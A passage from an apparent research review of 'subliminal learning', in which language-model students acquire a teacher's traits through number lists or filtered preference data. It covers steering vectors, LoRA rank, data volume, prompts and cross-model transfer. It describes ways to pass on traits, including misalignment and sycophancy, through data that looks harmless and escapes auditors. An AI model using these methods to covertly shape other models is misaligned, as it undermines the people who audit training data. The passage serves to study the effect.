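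### Steerability and the teacher's own preference

Tang and colleagues also question whether steerability explains transfer. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M with different settings to make 102 dog-loving teachers. For each teacher, they extracted a vector by comparing it with the base model on requests for numbers. They then added the vector to the base model and measured how much the probability of "dog" rose.

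The rank correlation between this increase and the student's gain was 0.796, close to the figure Blank and colleagues found across animals. But the teacher's own preference for dogs predicted transfer slightly better, with a correlation of 0.859, and is much easier to measure. It accounted for 73.8% of the variance in the students' ranking, and steerability added just 0.3 percentage points. Adjusted for teacher preference, steerability's correlation with transfer was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

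This weakens steerability as evidence for the vector account but does not refute that account. If the teacher's preference consists mainly of a vector, then asking the teacher about animals and adding its vector to the base model are two ways to measure the same thing. After adjusting for one, the other would add little to the prediction. Many measurements were also near their maximum. Sixty teachers gave "dog" a probability above 0.99, but their students' probabilities ranged from 0.036 to 0.968. Within this group, both measures predicted transfer much less well.

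The two studies also differ in that Tang and colleagues compared many teachers with the same trait, while Blank and colleagues compared different traits. Steerability could explain why a preference for cats transfers and one for raccoons does not, even if it explains little about why one dog teacher is more effective than another. The comparison across animals would be more convincing, though, with a similar adjustment for how strongly each prompt affected the teacher. If the raccoon prompt barely changed the teacher's answers, the teacher would have little preference to pass on by any mechanism.

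A teacher's stated preference doesn't fully predict what its students acquire, either. Tang and colleagues also trained teachers on documents that presented bears as popular animals, then used soft labels to train the students. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teachers' preference for bears about the same but substantially reduced the preference their students acquired.

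### How far the findings conflict

All the direct evidence shows that students of steered teachers learn the vector. Findings differ for prompted teachers, which most experiments on subliminal learning use. Blank and colleagues find a closely matching vector in these teachers' students, but Hadley and Gultepe do not.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the two groups measured. "You love cats" and "Tell me about cats" may shift a model's activations in different directions, so a student could match the first vector closely and the second hardly at all. The groups also measured at different positions. Blank and colleagues measured the cosine at the marker before the student's reply, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the reply. The models may matter too. Both groups used Llama 3.1 8B, but Blank and colleagues ran their tests of adding and removing vectors in that model on paraphrased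 text rather than numbers.

None of this explains why training a vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers fails. The choice of reference vector does not affect that test, and Morgulis and Hewitt had the same difficulty even though their vector could act at many layers. A useful cat vector may exist that training does not find. The teacher vector supplied only about a third of the prompt's benefit in predicting numbers, so another vector, unrelated to cats, might predict them better. A LoRA student can make many changes at once, and a shift toward cats could be one of them. With a steered teacher, an unrelated vector would not predict the numbers better, because the steering vector accounts for the whole difference between the teacher and the base model.

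If this is right, a vector trained on a prompted teacher's numbers should predict those numbers better than the teacher vector does. A more direct test would be to extract the student vector from Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students and add it to the base model. If the model then named the animal, their students would have learned a vector, though not the one the researchers were looking for. If it did not, the vector account would be wrong for those models.

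The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the title *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In several models, the average shift in a prompted student's activations accounts for much of its new preference, but this shift may be only the average of a more complicated change that the student learned. Dubiński and colleagues found that students can acquire skills that a vector at one layer only partly reproduces, so more complex traits may depend more on the parts of the change that the average leaves out.

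The balance may also depend on how tightly the training method restricts the student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) finds that restricting the student's changes strengthens transfer, and suggests that this is because restriction favours simpler solutions. A constant shift in one direction is a very simple solution, so restriction may favour it.

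## Dependence on the fine-tuning method and the prompt

If restricting a student's changes favours a simple shift toward the teacher's trait, subliminal learning should depend on how experimenters train the student. Nief and colleagues think the effect is an artifact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students on 10,000 lists of numbers at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. Most of the animal preferences that transferred grew stronger with rank up to a point and then faded, a pattern they call an inverted U. The table shows how often students named their teacher's animal, in percent.

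| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Transfer was strongest at LoRA rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 128 for one for eagles. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, and Blank and colleagues found the same in Qwen and two other models.

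Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the teacher's numbers either by learning the number patterns directly or by acquiring the preference entangled with them. On this view, some LoRA ranks push the student toward the entangled solution, while a student with more freedom to change its weights avoids it. Subliminal learning would then be of little concern to developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights.

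### Learning rate and rank

Nief and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.0002, for every rank, and set LoRA's constant α equal to the rank r. This puts low ranks at a disadvantage. With α = r, the correction to a weight matrix is a plain sum of r pieces,

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ

where each b is a column of B and each aᵀ a row of A. The optimizer they used, a version of Adam, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the rank. A correction with one piece therefore moves the model much less than one with 256 pieces, unless the experimenter raises the learning rate.

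Feng and colleagues first reproduced the inverted U at the shared learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. The decline also appeared for owls, dogs and dolphins, although Nief and colleagues had found no effect for dolphins.

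For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, after excluding students whose ordinary answers had become incoherent. This is a reasonable way to test whether a rank can transmit a trait, but it is less informative about what would happen in practice, where a developer would normally choose the rate that gives the best predictions on unseen data. When they chose rates that way, transfer of the cat and dolphin preferences still declined with rank, but the owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank.

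The results from the tuned students also cast some doubt on the argument that steerability determines which traits transfer. Feng and colleagues got strong transfer at rank 1 for frogs and rabbits, two of the animals that Blank and colleagues could not make Qwen name by steering. However, they did only one training run for each, and the transfer was strong only within a narrow range of learning rates. The preference for kangaroos also transferred, but the one for leopards did not transfer reliably. Some preferences that seemed impossible to transmit may only have needed different training settings.

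### The amount of data

Tuning the learning rate explains the weak results at low ranks but not at high ranks, where the number of distinct lists mattered most. Students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the cat preference with 10,000 lists, but with 500,000 it transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. For owls and dogs, 250,000 lists were enough at every LoRA rank, but full fine-tuning needed more and transferred the dog preference only with a million.

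Two other studies support the conclusion that traits can transfer at high ranks and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* tested Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, with 100,000 lists. Training raised the log-probability of the teacher's trait in the student's answers by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. An increase of 3.42 multiplies a probability by about 31. This measure can detect changes that sampled answers miss, which may be one reason the decline with rank looks so slight.

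Repeating a small dataset works less well than using a larger one. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over 10,000 lists, or 400,000 examples counting repeats. The students' preference for cats kept rising slowly, but the high-rank students ended up below the level that others reached after two passes over 25,800 lists, or 51,600 examples. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce their training lists and had stopped getting better at predicting new ones.

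Memorization is a plausible explanation. A student model with enough capacity can memorize 10,000 lists individually, even if training repeats them many times. Adding new lists makes memorization harder, so it becomes easier for the student to learn what the lists have in common, including the influence of the teacher's trait.

The main repetition experiment used lists from Blank and colleagues' published dataset. The program that generated the dataset reused random seeds, which determine its supposedly random choices, so the lists may be less varied than independent samples. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 independently sampled lists and reached similar conclusions, so the reused seeds do not explain why repetition works poorly. They are still a reason for caution about other results from the same dataset, because variety matters so much.

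### Restriction without low rank

If low rank helps because it restricts the student, other restrictions should help too. Feng and colleagues tested this by shrinking every entry θ of A and B slightly after each training step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher scored 0% without the penalty and 78% with it. An unpenalized rank-8 student scored 62%. This is strong evidence against an explanation specific to low rank, because both rank-128 students had the same number of trainable parameters.

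The penalty had, however, made the student's changes simpler. Their effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a change is spread, fell from 36.6 to 1.4.

Even in a fully fine-tuned student, a few directions of the weight change can be enough to produce the trait. One student was trained on a million lists from a teacher with a preference for owls. Its weight change had an effective rank of about 1,900, and it scored 86%. When the researchers kept only the eight strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix, the score fell to 19%. When they scaled those eight up to the size of the original change, it returned to 86%. Because the scaling exaggerates these directions, the test shows that they are enough to produce the trait, but not that they produce all of it in the original student.

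The best rank also depends on what the student has to learn. With enough noise images, the digit classifiers became more accurate as rank increased to about 16, presumably because recognising ten digits takes more than one or two directions. Feng and colleagues tested a more complicated trait in a language model, answering in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. It transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and did not transfer under full fine-tuning at any learning rate they tried.

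Traits pass more easily from steered teachers than from prompted ones. Students trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher with an added steering vector acquired its preference about equally well at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256. Fully fine-tuned students acquired it too, as Morgulis and Hewitt had reported. Blank and colleagues also saw traits pass from steered teachers under full fine-tuning, though more weakly than with LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore does not prevent subliminal learning in general, despite the failures with prompted teachers.

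### The choice of optimizer

Blank and colleagues proposed that subliminal learning also requires an adaptive optimizer, one that rescales each weight's step as Adam does. The rescaling keeps a few weights with very large gradients from dominating training. In their experiments, training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not pass on a preference for cats, even when they adjusted the learning rate to reach about the same training loss as Adam.

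They attributed the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose gradients were large enough to obscure the weak signal from the teacher's trait. To test this, they froze the tenth of the weights that Adam slows down most and used the same scale for all the others. The preference transferred, which supports their explanation but weakens the claim that adaptive scaling is essential, because Adam was used only to choose which weights to freeze.

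Other groups have since obtained transfer with plain SGD. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as Adam in Qwen, but Blank and colleagues tried the same settings and could not reproduce the result. In Pythia-160M, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer using SGD with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but they needed a much higher learning rate than for Adam.

Feng and colleagues' experiments explain part of the disagreement. They trained rank-8 Qwen students with SGD at a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the rate they used for Adam. After 4,500 steps, the cat preference had transferred from 100,000 distinct lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. With Adam, it also transferred from the repeated lists. Transfer does not require an adaptive optimizer, but using one seems to let a student acquire the trait from less varied data. Blank and colleagues used 10,000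 lists, so their negative result is no longer surprising. Nief and colleagues' success with SGD remains unexplained, because they also used 10,000 lists.

### Dependence on the system prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that students often show the trait only under the system prompt they had during training. Qwen uses a default prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.") when the user does not supply one, so experimenters usually train and test their students under the same prompt without choosing to.

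Nief and colleagues varied the training prompt and the test prompt separately. One alternative prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and another was empty. The table shows how often, in percent, rank-32 students named wolves when their teacher loved wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
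|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student trained under the Qwen prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, 12.9% under the empty prompt and 19.9% under the ChatGPT prompt. The last two figures are above 8.9%, but they probably don't reflect much transfer. Students trained under different prompts scored almost the same in those two tests, which suggests that the test prompt accounts for most of the difference from 8.9%.

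Using the same prompt in training and testing does not always produce transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, a preference for wolves transferred almost completely at several ranks, but a preference for cats did not transfer at any rank. The prompts also do not have to match exactly, and the presence of familiar text seems to matter more than its position. The researchers trained some students of an owl-loving teacher with the Qwen text as a system prompt, then tested them with the same text at the start of the user's message. At rank 128, these students named owls 57.9% of the time, compared with 13.5% when the text stayed in the system prompt.

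### Where the adapter acts

To find out which part of the prompt matters, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapter on for some tokens and off for others. They recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles when the adapter was on only at the "Qwen" tokens in the system prompt, and very little when it was on everywhere except at those tokens.

They narrowed this further to the feed-forward parts of the first half of the layers. A feed-forward part processes each token separately, while attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The adapter can therefore change the model's representation of "Qwen", and attention can carry that change to the answer about animals.

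A rank-1 correction shows how an adapter present at every token can act mainly at one. If x is a layer's input at some token, the correction adds

b(a · x)

to the output. If a resembles the input at "Qwen", the student gets a large shift there and a small one elsewhere. So a student can learn something like a steering vector that its prompt switches on. Training might favour this because the default prompt appears in every example, so a change there can influence all the numbers. Nief and colleagues say it is still unclear why training changes these particular weights.

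The signal does not depend on the word "Qwen". The researchers copied the outputs of the early feed-forward layers from a student with the preference into the original model, running under the ChatGPT prompt. This reproduced the preference at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer. They infer that attention still has to process the signal.

With an empty system prompt, the formatting markers around each message can take over the role of "Qwen". Switching the adapter on only at those markers recreated the preference, and removing the markers from both training and testing eliminated it. In Pythia, however, preferences transferred even though Tang and colleagues trained and tested it on plain text, with no system prompt or formatting markers.

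Full fine-tuning can also produce subliminal learning, which largely refutes the claim that LoRA causes it. There is good evidence, though, that LoRA makes it much easier to produce from a small dataset. Subliminal learning also depends on context, at least for Qwen students trained with LoRA on 10,000 lists. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training, so their results don't show whether more data or full fine-tuning would make a preference less dependent on the prompt.

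## Whether teacher and student must share an initialization

Subliminal learning depends so much on rank, data and prompt that one failed transfer between two different models proves little. The original experiments also don't show whether the teacher and student need the same base weights or only the same random initial weights. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 share neither, so a failed transfer between them cannot show which is needed.

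Some later experiments also failed, including those by Blank and colleagues with OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students of OLMo teachers named cats in 1.2% of their answers, compared with 2.0% for untrained Qwen. The rate for dogs was 5.2%, compared with 10.1%, and for tigers 2.6%, compared with 8.4%. With Qwen teachers and OLMo students, the largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%. Because these comparisons are with untrained models, they could hide a small transfer if training on any lists of numbers makes such answers rarer. Dubiński and colleagues did use a control when they tried to pass a letter-counting skill to a Nemotron model through a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The student scored 9.5% and the control student 9.3%.

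Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a hundred times as many lists as in a typical experiment. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, while untrained Llama never did in 1,000 answers. They ran each setting only once, but runs with 200,000 lists showed the same gap between the students. They also mention that Schrodi and colleagues found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. A preference may therefore pass between unrelated models, but very weakly.

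### Models that share part of their history

Tang and colleagues tested the condition much more systematically, using small models that differ in known ways. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M and retrained versions of it called PolyPythias. Some of these have the same random starting weights as the original but saw the pretraining data in a different order, and others differ in both starting weights and data order.

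The set also includes models that were supposed to have new random weights and the original data order. Tang and colleagues found that the weights saved after the first training step were identical to those of the original Pythia-160M, so these models had not started from new weights. The researchers trained two replacements.

They also retrained the original model with the same initial random weights, data order and recipe, but on eight processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds up gradients, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over 143,000 training steps. Transfer between the original and the retrained model was only about as strong as transfer between models that had seen the data in different orders. So even when two models start from the same random weights and use the same data and recipe, transfer between them can be much weaker than between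 two exact copies of one trained model.

The second family the researchers used was OLMo models with a billion weights, pretrained on three collections of text. Some of these models shared their random starting weights and others did not. Finally, the researchers paired Pythia-160M with two larger models, Pythia-410M and OLMo-1B, which cannot have started from the same weights as it.

### A test for rare transfer

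These models have had no post-training and do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete, such as "My favorite animal is the". They scored each model by the probability it gave the target animal as the next word, averaged over 50 such openings. They made each teacher by fine-tuning a base model on similar sentences ending in the animal's name. For a typical pair of base models, they made ten teachers with different training settings. They then trained students on each teacher's 10,000 lists, using 30 to 56 combinations of student settings. For each combination, they also trained a control student on lists from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

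An average over all students could miss transfer between different models if it happens only under a few settings. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, meaning students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair. With 560 students and 56 controls, about ten students would exceed the highest control by chance.

To see how large a count chance could produce, they used a permutation test. Each group contained the students with the same pair of base models and the same settings, plus their one control. They relabelled a random run in each group as the control, counted the exceedances again, and repeated this 20,000 times. If the teachers' preferences had made no difference, the real count should have resembled the shuffled counts. For Pythia models that differed in both random weights and data order, the real count was 5,010, while 95% of the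 shuffled counts were 586 or lower.

One weakness of this test is that the controls for a pair all learned from one set of lists, while the other students learned from ten teachers' lists. The other students' results could therefore vary more, and some could have beaten every control without acquiring a preference. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a separate check looked at two cases where cross-model transfer was large enough to measure. The probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 percentage points, and no other animal the researchers checked rose by more than 0.1.

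### Transfer through numbers

Every condition passed the test, with a p-value of 0.00005, the smallest that 20,000 permutations can give. The table shows gains in percentage points over the matching control, only for the students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
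| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| Same random weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Different random weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
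| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

Teacher and student therefore don't strictly need to share the same base weights or the same random weights. But transfer is usually far weaker without the same base weights, and the medians understate the difference because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls. When two Pythia models differed in both base weights and random weights, 81% of students failed to beat the controls, and half of the rest gained less than a percentage point. A gain that small can still be a large relative change, because the untrained 160M models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, but it would rarely be noticeable in a model's answers.

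The table doesn't reliably show how much sharing the teacher's random weights helps, because its conditions mix animals in different proportions. Tang and colleagues also compared students trained with the same settings, including those that had not beaten the controls. With a dog-loving Pythia teacher, a student that shared the teacher's random weights but not its data order gained 6.8 percentage points more on average than one that shared neither. Sharing only the data order made no significant difference. Students that shared the teacher's base weights gained 37.9 points more than those that shared only the random weights.

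In OLMo, starting from the same random weights gave no detectable advantage. This may be because the OLMo models that shared a start were trained on different datasets, while the Pythia models were trained on the same text in a different order. Training on different text may erase more of what two models have in common from their start. The experiment cannot rule out other differences between the two families as the cause.

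Transfer was also not statistically significant for some traits and model pairs. A preference for lions did not transfer significantly between Pythia models that shared only their data order (p = 0.057). In OLMo, 3 of the 15 pairs of different models showed no significant transfer, and all three had a teacher trained on the Dolma 1.7 dataset.

Transfer also depends on the amount of training. In Pythia, transfer between copies of the same model often peaked after three to ten passes through the lists and then declined, but transfer between different models was still rising after 20 passes. Such long training made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the largest cross-model gains in Pythia may not be typical of students a developer would want to use. Training did little damage in OLMo, so this objection applies less there. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the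 evidence mostly concerns favourite animals, with smaller tests of trees and colours.

### Transfer through probabilities

In the soft-label experiments, students that shared the teacher's base weights had no consistent advantage. Each student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its own continuations of passages from the Pile, Pythia's pretraining text. The teachers had acquired their preference from synthetic documents. The researchers excluded passages and continuations that mentioned animals, and compared each student with one whose teacher had learned from documents that didn't mention animals.

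Tang and colleagues tested preferences for bears and lions in every teacher-student combination of ten versions of Pythia-160M. Every student gave its teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not the student and teacher had the same base weights.

They then tried larger models and other families, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The bear preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In all four failures, the teacher had at least a billion weights and the student was Pythia-160M. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher that shared its base weights. Differences in the strength of the teachers' preferences do not fully explain this, because in five of those 13 pairs the teacher from the other model had the weaker preference of the two teachers.

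These results matter for developers who use on-policy distillation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether unrelated data can carry a trait between models, because the loss included animal names such as "bear", which have the same meaning in both models. When animal names were removed from the loss, some transfer remained between copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Most of the cross-model signal may therefore have come fairly directly from the animal names, which would make the lack of a same-model advantage unsurprising.

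### Senders and receivers

Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student often makes a large difference to transfer, even between models of the same size and design. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to a copy of itself, but acquired little from any of them. This suggests that transfer depends on more than how similar the two models are, since their similarity is the same in both directions.

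The sender is the teacher's base model, and the receiver is the student's. Some models are good senders to several partners, and others are good receivers. One retrained version of Pythia-160M passed a preference for dogs strongly to both the original and another copy, but acquired little from either. When trained on the sender's lists, the original eventually gained more of the preference than a student built on the sender itself. This was an exception: in 70 of 72 such comparisons in Pythia, students with the teacher's own base weights stayed ahead throughout training. How well a model sent or received also varied with the animal.

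To see when these abilities develop, the researchers used checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining. When students trained on lists of numbers, transfer between copies of the same Pythia checkpoint was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at different times in different versions of the model. Early teachers completed the test sentences with their animal almost every time, but their students acquired little of the preference, so the slow start was not due to a weak preference in the teachers.

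The researchers then paired 13 checkpoints, from step 75,000 to the last at step 143,000, in every combination. The checkpoint at step 85,000 was a poor student for all the teachers, but its lists gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave a copy of itself. A simple formula describes the results well. If M is the transfer from checkpoint t to checkpoint s,

M ≈ a_t b_s + c exp(−|t − s| / L)

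Here a_t measures how well checkpoint t sends and b_s how well checkpoint s receives. The last term adds extra transfer between checkpoints that are close together in training, where c sets its size and L sets its reach.

Suppose one checkpoint has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and another has a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Ignoring the last term, transfer from the first to the second is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but transfer in the other direction is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in transfer between pairs of Pythia checkpoints that the researchers left out when fitting it. It also worked well in three of four OLMo models. A good fit shows that the ability to send and the ability to receive vary separately, but it doesn't show what either consists of.

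With soft labels, the abilities to send and receive a trait both appeared much earlier. A teacher made from the checkpoint at step 2,000 could pass on a preference for bears to later checkpoints, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student at step 2,000. This was true in all 33 sets of comparisons. The ability to send appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to receive between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The timing for sending is harder to interpret because the teachers' own preferences were also growing over these steps.

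Some of the failures between unrelated models could be due to a student that is poor at picking up traits. Testing a model only with copies of itself can also be misleading, because a model that shows little transfer there may still be a good teacher or student when paired with a different model.

### Logit-linear selection

A trait can also cross between models when no model with the trait writes any of the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing dataset. Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A model scores the example with and without a system prompt s that describes the trait:

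w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here w is the preference gap of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, except that the baseline is no system prompt instead of a neutral one. Suppose that a model without a system prompt assigns two responses equal probability, and that a system prompt telling it to love owls makes the preferred one 1.05 times as likely as the other. Then w = log 1.05, or about 0.05. Such small values add up over thousands of examples, as the gaps in lists of numbers do.

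The experimenter keeps the highest-scoring examples and trains a student on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training assistants, and kept the top tenth of the examples. In the tests of animal preferences, they also removed every example that mentioned the animal. One student later mentioned an "elephant in the bushes" while giving advice about household budgets. Other students responded in a foreign language after training only on English examples. Still others gave harmful answers after training on examples selected with a prompt about an evil ruler.

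The proposed explanation treats the model's behaviour as one enormous table. Each row is a system prompt, each column is a prompt and a response, and each entry is the log-probability of that response. The low-rank hypothesis is that far fewer numbers than the table contains can reproduce it approximately:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) a vector for the prompt and response, each with about 10,000 entries. Substituting this into the score gives

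w ≈ [φ(s) − φ(∅)] · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

where ∅ means no system prompt. The first bracket is the direction in which the system prompt moves the model. A high score means that the difference between the two responses points partly in that direction. If training mainly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ alone, training on many high-scoring examples should move the student toward φ(s), so that it behaves as though it had the system prompt.

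Transfer between models requires the further assumption that ψ is approximately the same in different models. Syla and Li (2026) state this explicitly in their lecture notes on the method, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. If the assumption holds, an example that points toward owls in the model that scores it would also do so in another model. The notes cite earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who found that relationships between the rows of the table were consistent across several language models, even for responses made of random tokens.

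*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected examples kept their effect in students with other architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* independently supports this finding. It used the same dataset to pass on sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users) and misalignment, and the selected examples increased the trait more than a random selection did in every student model tested.

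The theory has less support than the method. Shetty's informal statement of the main theorem assumes that the model scoring the examples is approximately the same as the one the student starts from, so the theorem does not by itself predict transfer between families. That prediction depends on the assumption about ψ, which fits the results for numbers poorly. If ψ were the same in all models, the million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher should have affected Llama about as much as Qwen. Slides from a Stanford reading group, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), also leave open whether low rank is the explanation.

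Models may share much more of ψ for ordinary text than for lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues found that ordinary language transmits an influence to a different model more readily than numbers do. This would make sense if models learn similar word associations from similar books and websites, but differ in their accidental links between numbers and animals.

### Ordinary text as unrelated data

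Research on data poisoning has also found that preferences can pass between model families through harmless-looking text, though it is debatable whether such text is unrelated to the preference. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post on this research, says the effect "isn't strictly subliminal" because the text retains associations with its subject. For example, when asked for a colour that describes joy, a model with a favourable view of Catholicism answered "Gold." Some students also came to prefer something close in meaning, such as Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism or Lenin instead of Stalin. These near misses are hard to explain if the signal was a meaningless accident of the teacher's weights.

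Feng and colleagues tested one of these datasets for such associations. About one sample in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence" that pointed to Catholicism without naming it. A newer language model, acting as a judge, rejected about half of those samples and only 2% of the others. When they generated a new dataset and filtered it with this judge, a rank-1 student named Catholicism about half as often. This suggests that recognisable associations carried a good part of the signal, though the comparison used only one run and doesn't show what carried the rest.

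Even a meaningful signal can depend on the teacher. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the same bias appears in different words depending on which model wrote the text. An auditor who knows how a preference appears in one model's writing may therefore miss it in another's.

In the discussion below the forum post, one commenter proposes reserving "subliminal learning" for effects that do not transfer between different models and calling the rest "subtle generalization". This would make the shared-initialization requirement true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. Another participant replies that the mechanism may be the same in both cases, with many small pushes adding up, and that the only difference is whether the pushes go in the same direction across models. A third suggests a more useful distinction, between associations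 that exist in the world, such as tweed and Britain, and those that exist only inside a particular model.

By that standard, the Pythia results may not involve purely accidental associations. The 160M models that differed in both random weights and data order had still learned from the same text. If that text links certain numbers with dogs, both models could have learned the link, and a teacher's lists could pass on a preference through it. Long and Paulo's finding that the most effective numbers vary between such models suggests that shared links are not the main route, but they might still account for the small gains between different models. A test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, with the numbers consistently swapped for other numbers in one copy. If transfer depends on links in the text, it should largely disappear between these two models.

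## What can be transmitted

Most experiments measure subliminal learning by counting how often a student names its teacher's favourite animal. A student could score well without acquiring a preference if training had only made it more likely to mention that animal in answer to any question. The test also provides little evidence about whether a student can acquire a skill, a hidden rule or a tendency to cheat.

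### Preference or concept

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* varies the teacher's attitude to distinguish passing on a preference from passing on only the concept. The researchers prompted copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to love a trait, hate it, or just think about it. Each teacher wrote 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers, and the students trained on these with hard labels and rank-8 LoRA. The table shows how often the model named a cat when asked which animal it loved or hated.

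| Model | Names a cat as loved | Names a cat as hated |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that loves cats | 42% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that hates cats | 39% | 20% |

Students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher did. The 20% in the last row is an average over three students. One named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two did so in under 1%. These students seem to have picked up the topic of cats but little of the teacher's attitude toward them.

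Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of their answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. The contrast for owls was similar, but the rates were lower.

Sampled answers exaggerate this contrast. When asked for a favourite, students of teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the hated animal or colour about 5 to 40 times the probability it had before training, but it still rarely appeared as an answer. These students had also moved toward the trait, though much less than the students of loving teachers.

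The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The prompts for owl-loving and owl-hating teachers share an instruction to think about owls all the time and differ only in a few words about the attitude. A prompt that expressed hatred without that instruction would be a fairer test. The attitude does leave a trace in the students' weights, even where it hardly affects their answers.

The training text can also express its own attitude. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had two GPT-4.1 nano teachers paraphrase 1,000 sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. One teacher was prompted to love dolphins and the other had no prompt. Another model discarded any paraphrase that did not keep the original meaning, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

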